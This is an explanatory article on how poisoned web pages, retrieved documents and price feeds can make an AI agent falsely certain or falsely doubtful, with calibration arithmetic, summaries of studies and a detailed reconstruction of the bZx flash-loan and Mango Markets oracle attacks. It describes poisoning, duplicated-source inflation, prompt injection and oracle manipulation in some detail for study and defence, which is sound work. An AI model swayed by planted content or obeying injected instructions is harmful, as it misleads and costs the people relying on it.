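# Manipulating an AI agent's uncertainty through its retrieval and tool sources

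## How sources enter an agent's confidence

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps, calling tools and reading what they return before the next step. An agent booking a flight might look up fares, open an airline's refund page, query a customer database and then buy the ticket. A source is anything outside the model that the agent consults, such as a web page, document, database or price feed. Sources supply facts that the model never learned or that have changed since its training. They also largely determine how sure the agent is when it answers or acts.

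Someone who alters an agent's sources can make it sure of something false, or doubtful of something that the unaltered evidence settles, without touching the model. Security researchers call it poisoning when someone places or alters content in a source so that the system reading it makes mistakes. The problem is older than language-model agents. In 2020 an attacker took money from an automated lending platform by distorting a price that the platform relied on.

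### What happens when an agent looks something up

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Park et al., 2026) describes an agent's run as a chain of actions, observations and states. An action is anything the agent does, such as asking the user a question, calling a tool or planning. An observation is whatever comes back. The state holds the log of everything so far, plus the contents of any database behind the tools, which the agent can see only through tool calls. At each turn, the model picks its next action based on the log and the latest observation. A false observation in turn two therefore stays in the log and is still part of the input in turn nine.

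Web search follows the same loop. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, the model decides whether a request needs a search, which it does for current prices but usually not for settled facts, and writes a query that Anthropic's servers run. In the basic version, every result goes into the context window, the text the model uses to generate each next word. In newer versions, the model first writes and runs code that filters the results. Looking up a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison takes ten or more. OpenAI's equivalent tool also lets a model open a page, search within it and refine its queries as it reads. The model often consults more pages than it cites, so a page can influence an answer without being cited.

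In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question from passages it fetches from a document collection after receiving the question. The retrieval step usually scores passages by how well they match the question, and it does not check whether they are true.

The model treats fetched text as evidence because the text sits in the same window as the question, and the model's probabilities for the next word depend on everything in that window. Developers also want this, since an agent that ignored its search results would gain nothing from searching. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that supporting evidence raised the probability of the right answer in every model and dataset tested.

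Models also tend to repeat false claims from the passages they are given. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave misleading passages to three small models from the Qwen, Phi and Llama families. Of their 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted falsehood, 36.2% were wrong in some other way and 4.3% were right from the model's own memory. With the correct passage, the same models got between 53% and 73% of those questions right. This may be partly because models choose evidence more by its relevance to the question than by its credibility, as *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024) found for models of the LLaMA-2 era. *IRB* (2026) found that, on questions with a false premise, models that could recognize the premise as false from their own knowledge still tended to attempt an answer when given relevant documents. When the documents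 were plainly irrelevant, the models ignored them and did better.

### Reading confidence off a system

Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its answer being right, whether expressed in words, numbers or behaviour. The simplest way to get it is to ask the model, which may add "80%" to its answer or say it is fairly sure. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that this method adds almost no overhead and works on any model, but that models tend to give high, round numbers.

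An engineer can also estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so the engineer can look up the probability it gave its answer. One variant shows the model its own answer and measures the probability that it replies "True". Both methods need access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not reliably offer. The probabilities can also mislead, because the probability of a single answer is split between wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

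An engineer can also ask the model the same question ten times and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence, preferably after grouping answers that mean the same thing. This takes ten runs instead of one. The last signal is abstention, when the system declines to give a verdict. It is crude, but often the only signal a user sees.

None of these measures is very good on agent tasks yet. Oh and colleagues tested token-based measures and stated confidence on simulated customer-service jobs, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, both older than the current generation of models. The probability that a successful run got a better score than a failed one ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

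All of these methods have a more basic limit when it comes to poisoning, because they test the model and the fault lies outside it. If a false passage is in the context window, ten repeated answers will all draw on it and may agree perfectly. Lin and colleagues make the general point that no method applied to the model alone can capture uncertainty that comes from tools and retrieved documents.

### Calibration, with ten answers

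Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. A perfectly calibrated system is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level.

Suppose an agent answers ten questions. It gives five answers at 90% and gets four of them right. It gives the other five at 60% and gets three right. The 60% group is exactly as good as advertised, and the 90% group is ten points overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

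ECE = 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.80| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05

The Brier score skips the bins. It scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared distance between that and the confidence:

Brier = [4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²] / 10 = 0.205

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score, but they measure different things. An agent that put 70% on all ten answers would have an ECE of zero, since seven of the ten are right, yet its confidence would no longer help anyone decide which answers to check. The Brier score would reflect this loss, but only slightly, by rising to 0.21. ECE also depends on how the answers are binned, and ten answers are far too few to estimate either score reliably.

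Suppose someone poisons the sources so that two of the correct answers given at 60% confidence become wrong answers at 90%. ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.31 and the Brier score from 0.205 to 0.335. If the poisoning instead makes the agent decline two questions it would have answered correctly, neither score penalizes the missing answers, because both cover only the answers given. An evaluation that reports only calibration can therefore miss this kind of damage.

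### What each error costs

Sources can distort an agent's confidence in two ways. In false certainty, they make the agent highly confident in a wrong answer. In false uncertainty, the agent hedges or declines to answer even though the honest sources settle the question.

The harm from errors in an agent's confidence depends on how the agent uses that confidence. A common design lets the agent act alone above some threshold and makes it ask a person below it. Lin and colleagues trace the classic rule for setting the threshold to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. If a wrong action carries a loss of 1 and asking carries a loss of λ, the agent should act when its confidence is at least 1 − λ.

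In the booking example, suppose a mistaken purchase costs $100 and asking takes up $20 of someone's time. The agent should then buy without asking only if it is more than 80% confident that the fare is refundable. With honest sources, the agent would estimate a 30% chance and ask. A poisoned page raises that estimate to 90%, which lowers the expected loss from buying to $10, so the agent buys. The fare turns out not to be refundable, and the mistake costs $100 when asking would have cost $20.

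In the opposite case, honest sources leave the agent 95% confident that the fare is refundable, and buying carries an expected loss of $5. Planted doubts lower its confidence to 60%, so it asks a person instead, which costs $20. The extra $15 is small, but it is wasted every time the question comes up, and a person who gets many needless queries may start approving them unread. Asking also will not correct much if the person checks the same poisoned page.

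Under this design, an attacker gains nothing by moving confidence from 85% to 99%, since the agent buys the ticket either way. The attacker gains only by moving confidence across the threshold, which takes just a small push when confidence is already near it. A single threshold is a simplification, though. Lin and colleagues point out that opening the wrong file is easy to undo but sending an email to the wrong recipient is not, so the same risk of error can call for different responses.

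### What the attacker can touch

The threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can do) gives the attacker only weak powers. The attacker can write to some of the sources by publishing a web page, posting a comment, adding a document to a shared collection, or trading on a market that supplies a feed's prices. Anyone with a website has some of these powers. The attacker cannot see or change the model, its instructions or its weights (the numbers set during training). The threat model also assumes that the other sources have not been manipulated.

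Other research on manipulated confidence assumes an attacker with more access. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, altered the prompt itself, including the user's question and the system's standing instructions, and cut average stated confidence by up to 30%. Their main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are now several generations old. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, fine-tuned the model itself so that a trigger in the input raised its uncertainty without changing its answers.

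The threat model also excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document and the agent obeys them. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates how false content differs from prompt injection with an example of two ticket sellers. One puts a command on its page telling the agent to disregard cheaper competitors. The other promises to refund most of the price but doesn't intend to. A filter that looks for hidden commands won't catch the second page, which contains only a false statement, and false claims generally look like true ones on the surface.

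Developers' rules for handling retrieved text give firmer guidance on injected instructions than on false information. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says the model should treat instructions inside search results and tool outputs as information, not commands. A model that followed this rule perfectly would be immune to prompt injection, but it would still have to decide whether the information was true. For that, the document calls for good judgment, such as reasonable trust in a well-established programming tool and scepticism towards unreliable websites.

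In 2025, Schlichtkrull tested the judgment of 19 models acting as research agents. Each model's search had returned a misleading document, and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. Across 60 invented scenarios, the unprotected models passed on between 61.7% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 98.3% of the documents. For all 19 models, a background check on the source lowered the rate more than a fact-check of the claim did. With both checks, the range was 0% to 31.7%. All these models are older than the current generation, and the test measured what they passed on, not how confident they were. Still, the drop in the rate suggests that much of the weakness came from missing information about the source, which an agent could in principle find.

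### How much a report should move an agent

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence ought to shift a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the report counts as evidence. The rule gives a standard for judging a language model's confidence, even though no model does this calculation as it reads.

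An agent starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a fare is refundable. It consults a source with reliability 0.65, which reports the truth 65% of the time whether or not the fare is refundable. If the source reports that the fare is refundable, the likelihood ratio is 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.86. The agent's odds are now about 1.86 to 1, which is a probability of 0.65.

Suppose three such sources each check for themselves and report the same thing. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that once the truth is fixed, one source's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The ratios then multiply. Two reports bring the probability to about 0.78, and three give odds of 1.86³, or about 6.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.87.

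But suppose two of the three pages are verbatim copies of the other one. Given the original, each copy was certain to contain the same claim whether that claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the correct confidence stays at 0.65. Lin and colleagues give the same result for votes among agents, where any number of perfectly correlated votes counts as one. Reports that are only partly dependent usually carry more weight than a single report but less than the same number of independent ones.

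In the booking example, an agent with 0.65 confidence is below its 80% threshold, so it asks. If it counts the copies as independent, its confidence rises to 0.87 and it buys, estimating an expected loss of about $13. The actual expected loss is $35, more than the $20 cost of asking. Copies are also easy to make, and counting ten of them as independent reports would raise the same agent's confidence to 0.998.

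The reliability of 0.65 assumed above is wrong for a page that an attacker controls. If the attacker would post the claim whether or not it were true, the page's likelihood ratio is 1, and the agent should give no weight even to the original. The agent cannot tell this from the text, so it has to know something about where the report came from.

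## What web search does to confidence when nobody is attacking

When an agent reads a poisoned page and then states 95% confidence in a wrong answer, the attack may have caused little of that confidence, because language models are often that sure of their mistakes after reading ordinary search results. Judging an attack's effect therefore requires knowing how confident the same kind of agent is, and how often it is right, when nobody has tampered with its sources.

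### Confidence in wrong answers

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether all tools make agents overconfident or only some. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model several generations old, in three setups. In direct prompting, the model answered from memory. In prompted tool use, its instructions let it call a tool, without further training. In trained tool use, the researchers first fine-tuned it to use the tool over several turns, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. For factual questions, the tool was a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, standing in for the web. For math problems, it was a Python interpreter.

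Their measure is mean confidence on incorrect predictions, the average confidence the model states when its answer is wrong. They calculated it only over questions that the model got wrong in all three settings, so the comparison always covers the same questions:

mean confidence on incorrect predictions = sum of stated confidence on those questions / number of those questions

Each cell below gives accuracy first, then this measure. Natural Questions and HotpotQA are sets of factual questions, AIME is an American high-school math competition, and MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier math problems.

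| Test | Tool | Direct prompting | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | search | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | code | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | code | 15.7%, 0.968 | 5.8%, 0.904 | 19.8%, 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | code | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

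Web search made the model more accurate but also raised its confidence in the answers it still got wrong. A code tool lowered its confidence in wrong answers, even where the model used the tool poorly and became less accurate. Both changes in confidence were statistically significant when trained tool use was compared with direct prompting.

Search and code differed only in which direction they moved the model's confidence. After training with code, the model was still 87% confident in its wrong AIME 2024 answers, about as confident as it had been in its wrong Natural Questions answers before it could search. The model used search only for factual questions and code only for math, so some of the difference may come from the subject rather than the tool.

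### Why search results may inflate confidence

Xuan and colleagues classify search, document retrieval and data services as evidence tools, because they return open-ended material that may be irrelevant or wrong. Their verification tools include code interpreters, calculators, symbolic solvers and SQL database queries, which give the same output for the same input and often fail visibly.

The researchers base their explanation on those visible failures. A faulty program often stops with an error message, which is evidence of a mistake. A search engine returns pages for almost any query, and the pages usually share words with the question whether or not they answer it. The model may then become more confident simply because it searched. Pages that would look equally relevant whether the answer was right or wrong should leave its confidence unchanged. This explanation fits the numbers, but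 the researchers did not test it directly.

The grouping also doesn't reliably show which tools an attacker can exploit. A badly written SQL query produces an error, but a well-written one will return a false record without any error if the database contains one.

### Fewer errors, held more firmly

Confidence on wrong answers is a poor measure of overall calibration. If the model averaged about 88% confidence across all of Natural Questions when answering from memory, where it was right 15.5% of the time, it was overconfident by roughly 72 points. After training with search, its expected calibration error was 0.528, or about 53 points. The 72-point figure is a rough estimate, but the comparison suggests that search narrowed the overall gap between confidence and accuracy while making the model more confident in its remaining wrong answers.

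Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, compared calibration with and without retrieval more directly. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all older than the current generation. Without retrieval, the models' average calibration error across four question sets ranged from 0.538 to 0.682. Every retrieval setup lowered it for every model, though only to between 0.409 and 0.583. But Xuan and colleagues cite two 2025 benchmarks of browsing agents in which calibration error was higher with tools than without.

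Good sources can make an overconfident agent look well calibrated, because they raise its accuracy closer to its confidence. When Xuan and colleagues replaced the old Wikipedia copy with live web search, the small Qwen model's accuracy on a set of short factual questions rose from about 35% to 76%. Its calibration error with the Wikipedia copy had been 0.610. An agent that is right 76% of the time can be overconfident by at most 24 percentage points (0.24) on average, even if it always claims to be certain.

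An attack would remove that appearance. An agent that states about 95% confidence when it is wrong would usually pass the 80% threshold in the booking example, so an attacker would only have to change its answer.

### What the other passages do

A real search usually returns a mix of useful and useless pages. To separate their effects, Liu and colleagues gave models a passage containing the correct answer, either alone or with two others written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The added passages were related to the question but did not answer it, were irrelevant to it, or supported a wrong answer.

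The table gives average calibration error across four question sets. The ranges cover three positions for the correct passage in the input, because models can react differently to text at the beginning and end.

| Passages supplied | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| With two related passages | 0.139–0.145 | 0.127–0.137 |
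| With two irrelevant passages | 0.162–0.164 | 0.116–0.124 |
| With two contradictory passages | 0.445–0.525 | 0.462–0.509 |

Liu and colleagues show the changes in confidence only in plots, for two of the question sets. Related and irrelevant passages raised average confidence, although neither kind gave the model new evidence for its answer. With contradictory passages, confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone. Most of the extra calibration error must therefore have come from right answers becoming wrong with little change in confidence.

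Contradictory passages also made confidence less useful for spotting mistakes. For the Llama model, the probability that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.68 to between 0.43 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

The related and irrelevant passages better represent search when nobody is attacking. Two invented passages alongside one correct passage look more like deliberate poisoning, although outdated and mistaken pages can produce the same mixture by accident.

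### Training agents to be less sure

Both groups tried to correct the overconfidence through training. Xuan and colleagues started from an existing reward based on the Brier score. If q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². At zero confidence, both earn 0, so a model can avoid penalties by answering badly and stating zero confidence. With this reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

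Their own version keeps the two cases apart:

- A right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²).
- A wrong answer earns −β₂q².

The positive constants β₁ and β₂ set how strongly confidence affects the reward. A right answer now earns at least 1, and a wrong one at most 0. Calibration error fell to 0.303, and accuracy rose slightly to 45.5%. On short factual questions from a set not used in training, calibration error fell from 0.610 to 0.192. The same reward also improved the code-using agent, but its calibration error on AIME 2024 was still 0.573.

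*DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) retested this reward on Qwen2.5-7B with eight question sets. The reward lowered average calibration error from 0.518 to 0.300, but this time accuracy fell from 37.0% to 33.5%. The paper's own method reached 0.178 with no loss of accuracy. In that method, the model states its confidence after the last search and again after the answer, and training rewards both statements.

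They chose this design because the earlier confidence reading was better calibrated and seemed to shape the later one. To test this, they took runs that had ended in wrong answers and replaced the model's internal activity at a single point with the average from successful runs. Replacing it just after the model stated its confidence in the evidence moved its final confidence about five times as much as replacing it at the end of the answer. In these small models, much of the confidence a user sees seems to form after the agent finishes reading its sources and before it writes an answer.

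Liu and colleagues instead trained models to ignore irrelevant passages and to answer from memory if no passage helps or if the passages contradict each other. They built about 2,000 training examples from the models' own responses, keeping those in which the model judged the passages correctly and stated confidence that matched the outcome. Average calibration error fell by 0.09 to 0.15, depending on the model. Three models became slightly more accurate, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost about five points of accuracy.

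The rule about contradictions can make a model discard correct evidence. In one example, a question about a cartoon alien's home planet came with one correct passage and two false ones. The original model chose a false answer with 80% confidence. The trained model set aside all three passages, including the correct one, and invented another wrong answer with 10% confidence. Its low confidence was appropriate, but anyone able to add a contradictory passage could exploit this rule to make an agent disregard accurate evidence and become less confident than it should be.

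### When several sources agree

Comparing sources seems a natural way for an agent to decide how sure to be. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) built a claim checker that searches Wikipedia, Google and PubMed (a database of biomedical research) for both a claim and its opposite, so that it also finds evidence against the claim. A language model then gives a verdict based on each source, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to that verdict. They tested five models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Phi-4, all older than the current generation.

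When all three sources led to the same verdict, the model's confidence was high and varied little. It was lower and more spread out when only two agreed, and lowest when none did. This pattern was clearer for scientific and health claims than for political ones. Biswas and Uzuner show it in plots but don't give numbers.

The model judged each source separately, so the agreement itself cannot have made it more confident. More likely, some claims are easier to check, and easy claims lead to verdicts that are confident and agree with each other. The plots also don't show how often the unanimous verdicts were right, which a user would need to know before relying on them. The three sources are not fully independent either, since a Google search can return Wikipedia pages and PubMed abstracts.

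On scientific claims, pooling the evidence gave higher accuracy than the best single source for four of the five models. On a set of political claims, it gave lower accuracy than Google alone for all five, by 9 to 12 points.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models may be better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), calibration error was 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.344 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Newer models are now available.

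A strong model can still be badly overconfident after a multi-step search. Lin and colleagues gave the same 300 HotpotQA questions to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemini 3.1 Pro, allowing each up to six steps of searching and answering. At every step, the agent stated the probability that its final answer would be right. Gemini was right more often (71.7% against 65.7%), but its calibration error across all steps was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125).

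The Qwen model's score was lower partly because its errors cancelled out. The model was underconfident by 17 points at the first step and overconfident by 32 points at the sixth. Gemini was overconfident throughout, by about 25 points early on and 61 points late, although the late figure rests on only 13 readings. Two smaller models doing simulated household tasks were also overconfident late in the run.

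Long runs often fail. The Qwen agent succeeded in 77% of the runs that ended after three steps, but only 13% of the 15 that reached the limit. An agent still searching at step six should therefore be less confident, but its stated confidence does not fall enough. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, though it still helped rank likely successes above likely failures.

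Lin and colleagues did not run their agents without search, so their results cannot show whether search caused the overconfidence. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models with and without search, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models forecast 150 events on Kalshi, a betting exchange, at five points in each market's life. The researchers compared each model's Brier score with that of the market price, on a scale where 0 means as good as the market and negative scores are worse.

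Search improved the overall score of all ten models, by about 0.14 to 0.59. But it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point, and for seven of the ten models on political questions. On those questions, GPT-5.2 scored −0.005 without search, nearly matching the market, and −0.484 with it. The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence, so these results do not show whether search made these larger models more confident in their mistakes, as it did with the 3-billion-parameter model.

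The effect of contradictory evidence seems to carry over. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and o3, with one misleading page at the top of their search results. Their accuracy fell sharply, but their confidence stayed high and they barely searched more than usual. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls, compared with 6.45 under ordinary conditions.

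## Price oracles in decentralised finance: the bZx attack and its successors

Many financial programs take a price from an outside source and move money based on it. Unlike a language-model agent, which can treat what it reads as uncertain but seldom does, these programs can only treat the price as certain. Their transactions are recorded on public ledgers, so researchers can reconstruct how much money a false price cost.

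### Lending by program

Decentralised finance (DeFi) offers loans, trading and other financial services through smart contracts. These are programs that run on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep synchronised. In 2020 most DeFi contracts ran on Ethereum, whose currency is ether (ETH).

A lending program cannot check a borrower's income or sue over a bad debt, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan. In *So you want to use a price oracle*, the security researcher samczsun (2020) gives the example of a program that requires collateral worth 150% of the loan. With ETH at $400, a borrower who deposits 375 ETH, worth $150,000, can borrow up to $100,000. If ETH falls, the program can sell the collateral while it still covers the debt. But if the program uses too high a price for ETH when it makes the loan, the borrower can borrow more than the collateral is worth and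 never repay.

A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, cannot get the price of ETH by itself. It relies on a price oracle, a service that supplies asset prices. Some oracles copy prices from ordinary exchanges onto the blockchain, so users must trust whoever does the copying. Others read the price from an automated exchange on the same blockchain. These are always up to date and do not require trusting anyone, but anyone who trades on the exchange can move the price.

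An automated exchange holds a pool of two assets and trades with anyone under a fixed formula. In the most common design, the constant-product pool, the amounts of the two assets must multiply to the same number before and after every trade. The price is the ratio of the two amounts, so a trade of a given size moves the price more in a smaller pool.

Take a pool of 1,000 ETH and 200,000 dollars. It prices ETH at 200, and the product is 200 million. Someone now sells 1,000 ETH into it. The pool holds 2,000 ETH, so it can keep only 100,000 dollars, and it pays out the rest. Ignoring fees, the new price is 100,000 / 2,000 = 50. A single trade has cut the quoted price by three quarters, although ETH is worth the same as before everywhere else. In general, selling d ETH into a pool that holds x ETH gives:

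new price = old price × (x / (x + d))²

In a pool ten times as deep, the same sale would lower the price only to about 165. The finance professor Jayanth Varma points out that such a pool will execute a trade of any size, but the price gets worse as the trade gets larger.

Other traders normally push the price back up by buying the pool's cheap ETH and selling it elsewhere at a profit. But they need time, and an attacker needs a lot of ETH to move a deep pool. Flash loans remove both obstacles. The borrower takes out and repays a flash loan within one blockchain transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay it by the end, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender runs almost no risk and asks for no collateral. By September 2020 the largest flash-loan pool, Aave, offered more than $1 billion for a fee of 0.09%. Since a transaction runs without interruption, nobody else can trade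 while the price is wrong.

### The attack of 18 February 2020

bZx was a lending platform on Ethereum. Among the collateral it accepted was sUSD, a token that its issuer, Synthetix, designed to be worth one dollar. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, reconstructed from the public record how someone used it to empty part of the platform.

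Before the attack, one ETH cost 268.30 sUSD. With money from a flash loan of 7,500 ETH, the attacker bought enough sUSD to push the rate down to 106.05 and 108.44 at the two venues bZx took its price from, so each sUSD looked more valuable there. The rate on other platforms stayed at 268.30. The attacker could trade but had no access to bZx's code or anyone's private keys.

The attacker put up about 1.1 million sUSD as collateral. At the undisturbed rate, this was worth 4,099 ETH and would have supported a loan of about 2,733 ETH under bZx's 150% collateral requirement. At the distorted rate, bZx valued it at more than 10,000 ETH and lent 6,799 ETH. The attacker kept the ETH and abandoned the collateral. bZx's lenders lost about 2,700 ETH. The attacker gained 2,381 ETH, then worth about $635,000, and paid a transaction fee of $119.

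It was the second attack on bZx in three days. The first, on 15 February, cost less and had a different main cause, a safety check in bZx's code that failed to run. bZx's co-founder Kyle Kistner blamed the second on bad price data, according to CoinDesk's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About the DeFi Flash Loan Attack*.

### Whether the two venues were independent

Qin and colleagues describe two exchanges that together served as bZx's oracle, but others count only one. Mudit's *bZx Hacked Again! Hacker made more than 2378 ETH* (2020), published on the day of the attack, called the platform's single price oracle a vulnerability. Oosthoek's *Flash Crash for Cash* (2021) also blames reliance on one source.

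Both counts are defensible. The unsigned notes *bZx Second Hack* explain that bZx took its price from a single service, Kyber. Kyber draws on reserves that other parties supply and sends each trade to whichever reserve has the best rate. It had two reserves for sUSD. One was a pool on the exchange Uniswap. The other used a different formula, but its price also rose automatically as people bought.

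Unlike in the duplicated web page example, neither reserve copied the other's price, but one person could move both prices in the same transaction with the same borrowed money. The prices therefore weren't independent evidence. Once that person had a reason to move one, an error in the other became very likely too. In Qin and colleagues' reconstruction, the loan depended on the less distorted of the two prices, but this made almost no difference.

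bZx had a safeguard, and it failed for the same reason. In September 2019, five months before the attack, samczsun (2019), in *Taking undercollateralized loans for fun and for profit*, had shown that a manipulated reserve could fool bZx. After several partial repairs, bZx began comparing the price for buying a token with the price for selling it, and refusing the loan if the gap was too wide. samczsun judged that this would work as long as every token had at least one reserve that nobody could manipulate, which was then true of all the tokens bZx accepted. It wasn't true of sUSD in February. Both of its reserves kept a small, constant gap between buying and selling however far the price moved, so the check passed. It tested only whether the source agreed with itself, much like asking a model the same question ten times.

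Each reserve gave the rate at which it would have traded, so neither misreported anything. samczsun argued in 2019 that an exchange's rate is accurate if someone can trade at it, whereas a lender needs a rate close to what the asset would fetch in general. bZx treated the reserves' rates as general market prices.

Dependence can also be harder to see than it was here. In December 2019 Synthetix was using a price feed that its operators assembled outside the blockchain, which seemed to put it beyond a trader's reach. But a trader moved Synthetix's price for a token called MKR by buying and selling it on Uniswap. samczsun thinks the feed was probably taking its price from Uniswap. If so, a user who compared the feed with Uniswap would have seen them agree, but the agreement would not have been independent evidence that the price was right.

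### Defences and what they give up

Because the false price in an attack like this lasts only a moment, one remedy is to use a time-weighted average price, which counts each price in proportion to how long it lasted. Another is to use the median, the middle value of the sorted readings. The table shows the price each method would give for a pool that normally prices ETH at 200, with one reading a minute for an hour.

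| Situation | Latest price | One-hour average | One-hour median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trader holds the price at 50 for one minute | 50 | 197.50 | 200 |
| ETH really falls to 50, ten minutes later | 50 | 175 | 200 |
| ETH really falls to 50, 31 minutes later | 50 | 122.50 | 50 |

Both methods filter out all or nearly all of the one-minute distortion, but they also filter out much of a real crash. Ten minutes into one, a lender using the median would still value ETH at four times its market price, and under a 150% collateral rule would lend $133 against ETH worth $50. The delay alone gives borrowers a reason to keep the loan and abandon their collateral, even though no attacker has touched the source.

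Shortening the window reduces the delay but makes manipulation cheaper. *Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tries to reduce this trade-off with a program that estimates a running median without storing every past price, then combines estimates from windows of different lengths. On 4.13 million prices from 2022 and 2023, the program cut the average price error by 15.3% and the delay by 49.3% compared with a time-weighted average. Cost is the other reason averages are more common than medians. The researchers estimate that querying an ordinary median oracle on Ethereum uses about three times as much paid computation as querying an average.

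A lender can also take the median across sources instead of across time. Suppose a lender had read five feeds on the day of the bZx attack, the two distorted ones and three that still showed 268.30. The mean would have been about 204, but the median would have been 268.30. With only three feeds, including the same two distorted ones, the median would have been 108.44. A median tolerates bad feeds, whatever they report, as long as they are a minority. The theory of how many bad sources a system can tolerate applies to much more than prices. In practice the feeds come from a group of reporters, such as the operators in the Chainlink network, who each submit a price. Users must then trust the reporters, and samczsun warns that their updates may arrive late when the market is moving fast and the blockchain is congested.

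The code that combines the feeds also has to work. In June 2019, one of several feeds behind Synthetix overstated the price of the Korean won a thousandfold. Because of other faults, the system accepted the wrong price, and a trading bot made more than $1 billion on paper before its owner agreed to return the money for a reward.

A lender can also refuse prices that look wrong. DDEX, an exchange that samczsun had found vulnerable in 2019, fixed its oracle by keeping the price of DAI, another dollar token, between $0.95 and $1.05. A similar limit on sUSD would have stopped the bZx attack, which depended on a dollar token appearing to be worth about $2.60. This approach suits only assets with a known target price, and it gives a wrong price if the asset really moves outside the limits. If DAI fell to $0.80, the oracle would still report $0.95.

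For assets without a target, *SecPLF* (Arora, Feng and colleagues, 2024) adapts the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to halt trading after a sharp move. It stores each asset's last price and update time, and stops the lender from using the oracle if the price has moved past a threshold, set at the smallest distortion that would make an attack profitable. This reduces availability, because the breaker would also be triggered by a real crash, which is when borrowers most need to add collateral or repay. An attacker who only wants to stop the service could also try to trip the breaker, just as an attacker might make an agent decline a question it could have answered.

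The simplest defence against flash loans is to make users wait at least until the next block (the next batch of transactions) between entering and leaving the system. Other traders can then correct the price before the user leaves. But the delay also stops legitimate programs from combining several services in one transaction, and samczsun notes that an attacker working with whoever assembles the blocks might still keep other traders out.

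bZx itself chose more sources. Within a month, as The Block's *bZx outlines changes in development framework after DeFi lending protocol exploits* (2020) recounts, it planned to take prices from Chainlink at first and later to add Band, another reporting network, and a newer version of Uniswap.

### Mango Markets and the limits of honest feeds

Adding more price feeds helps when some of them misreport the market price. In October 2022, however, Avraham Eisenberg took more than $100 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform, by moving the market price itself.

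The collateral was a position that gained value when Mango's own token, MNGO, went up. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission alleged in January 2023 that Eisenberg bought large amounts of MNGO on the three exchanges whose prices fed Mango's oracle. The token's price rose more than tenfold within an hour, and Eisenberg borrowed against the inflated position. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), Eisenberg sold MNGO minutes after getting the loan, which crashed the price. The crash raised the value of a second position, a bet against the token, and Eisenberg borrowed against that too.

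Taking the median of the three exchanges would not have helped, because all three had moved and their prices came from real trades. Using ten exchanges would have helped only by making the purchases more expensive. Combining prices over time would have worked somewhat better. If a price stays at ten times its old level for twenty minutes, a one-hour average rises to four times the old level, and a one-hour median doesn't move at all. But someone who can afford to hold the price up for longer defeats both.

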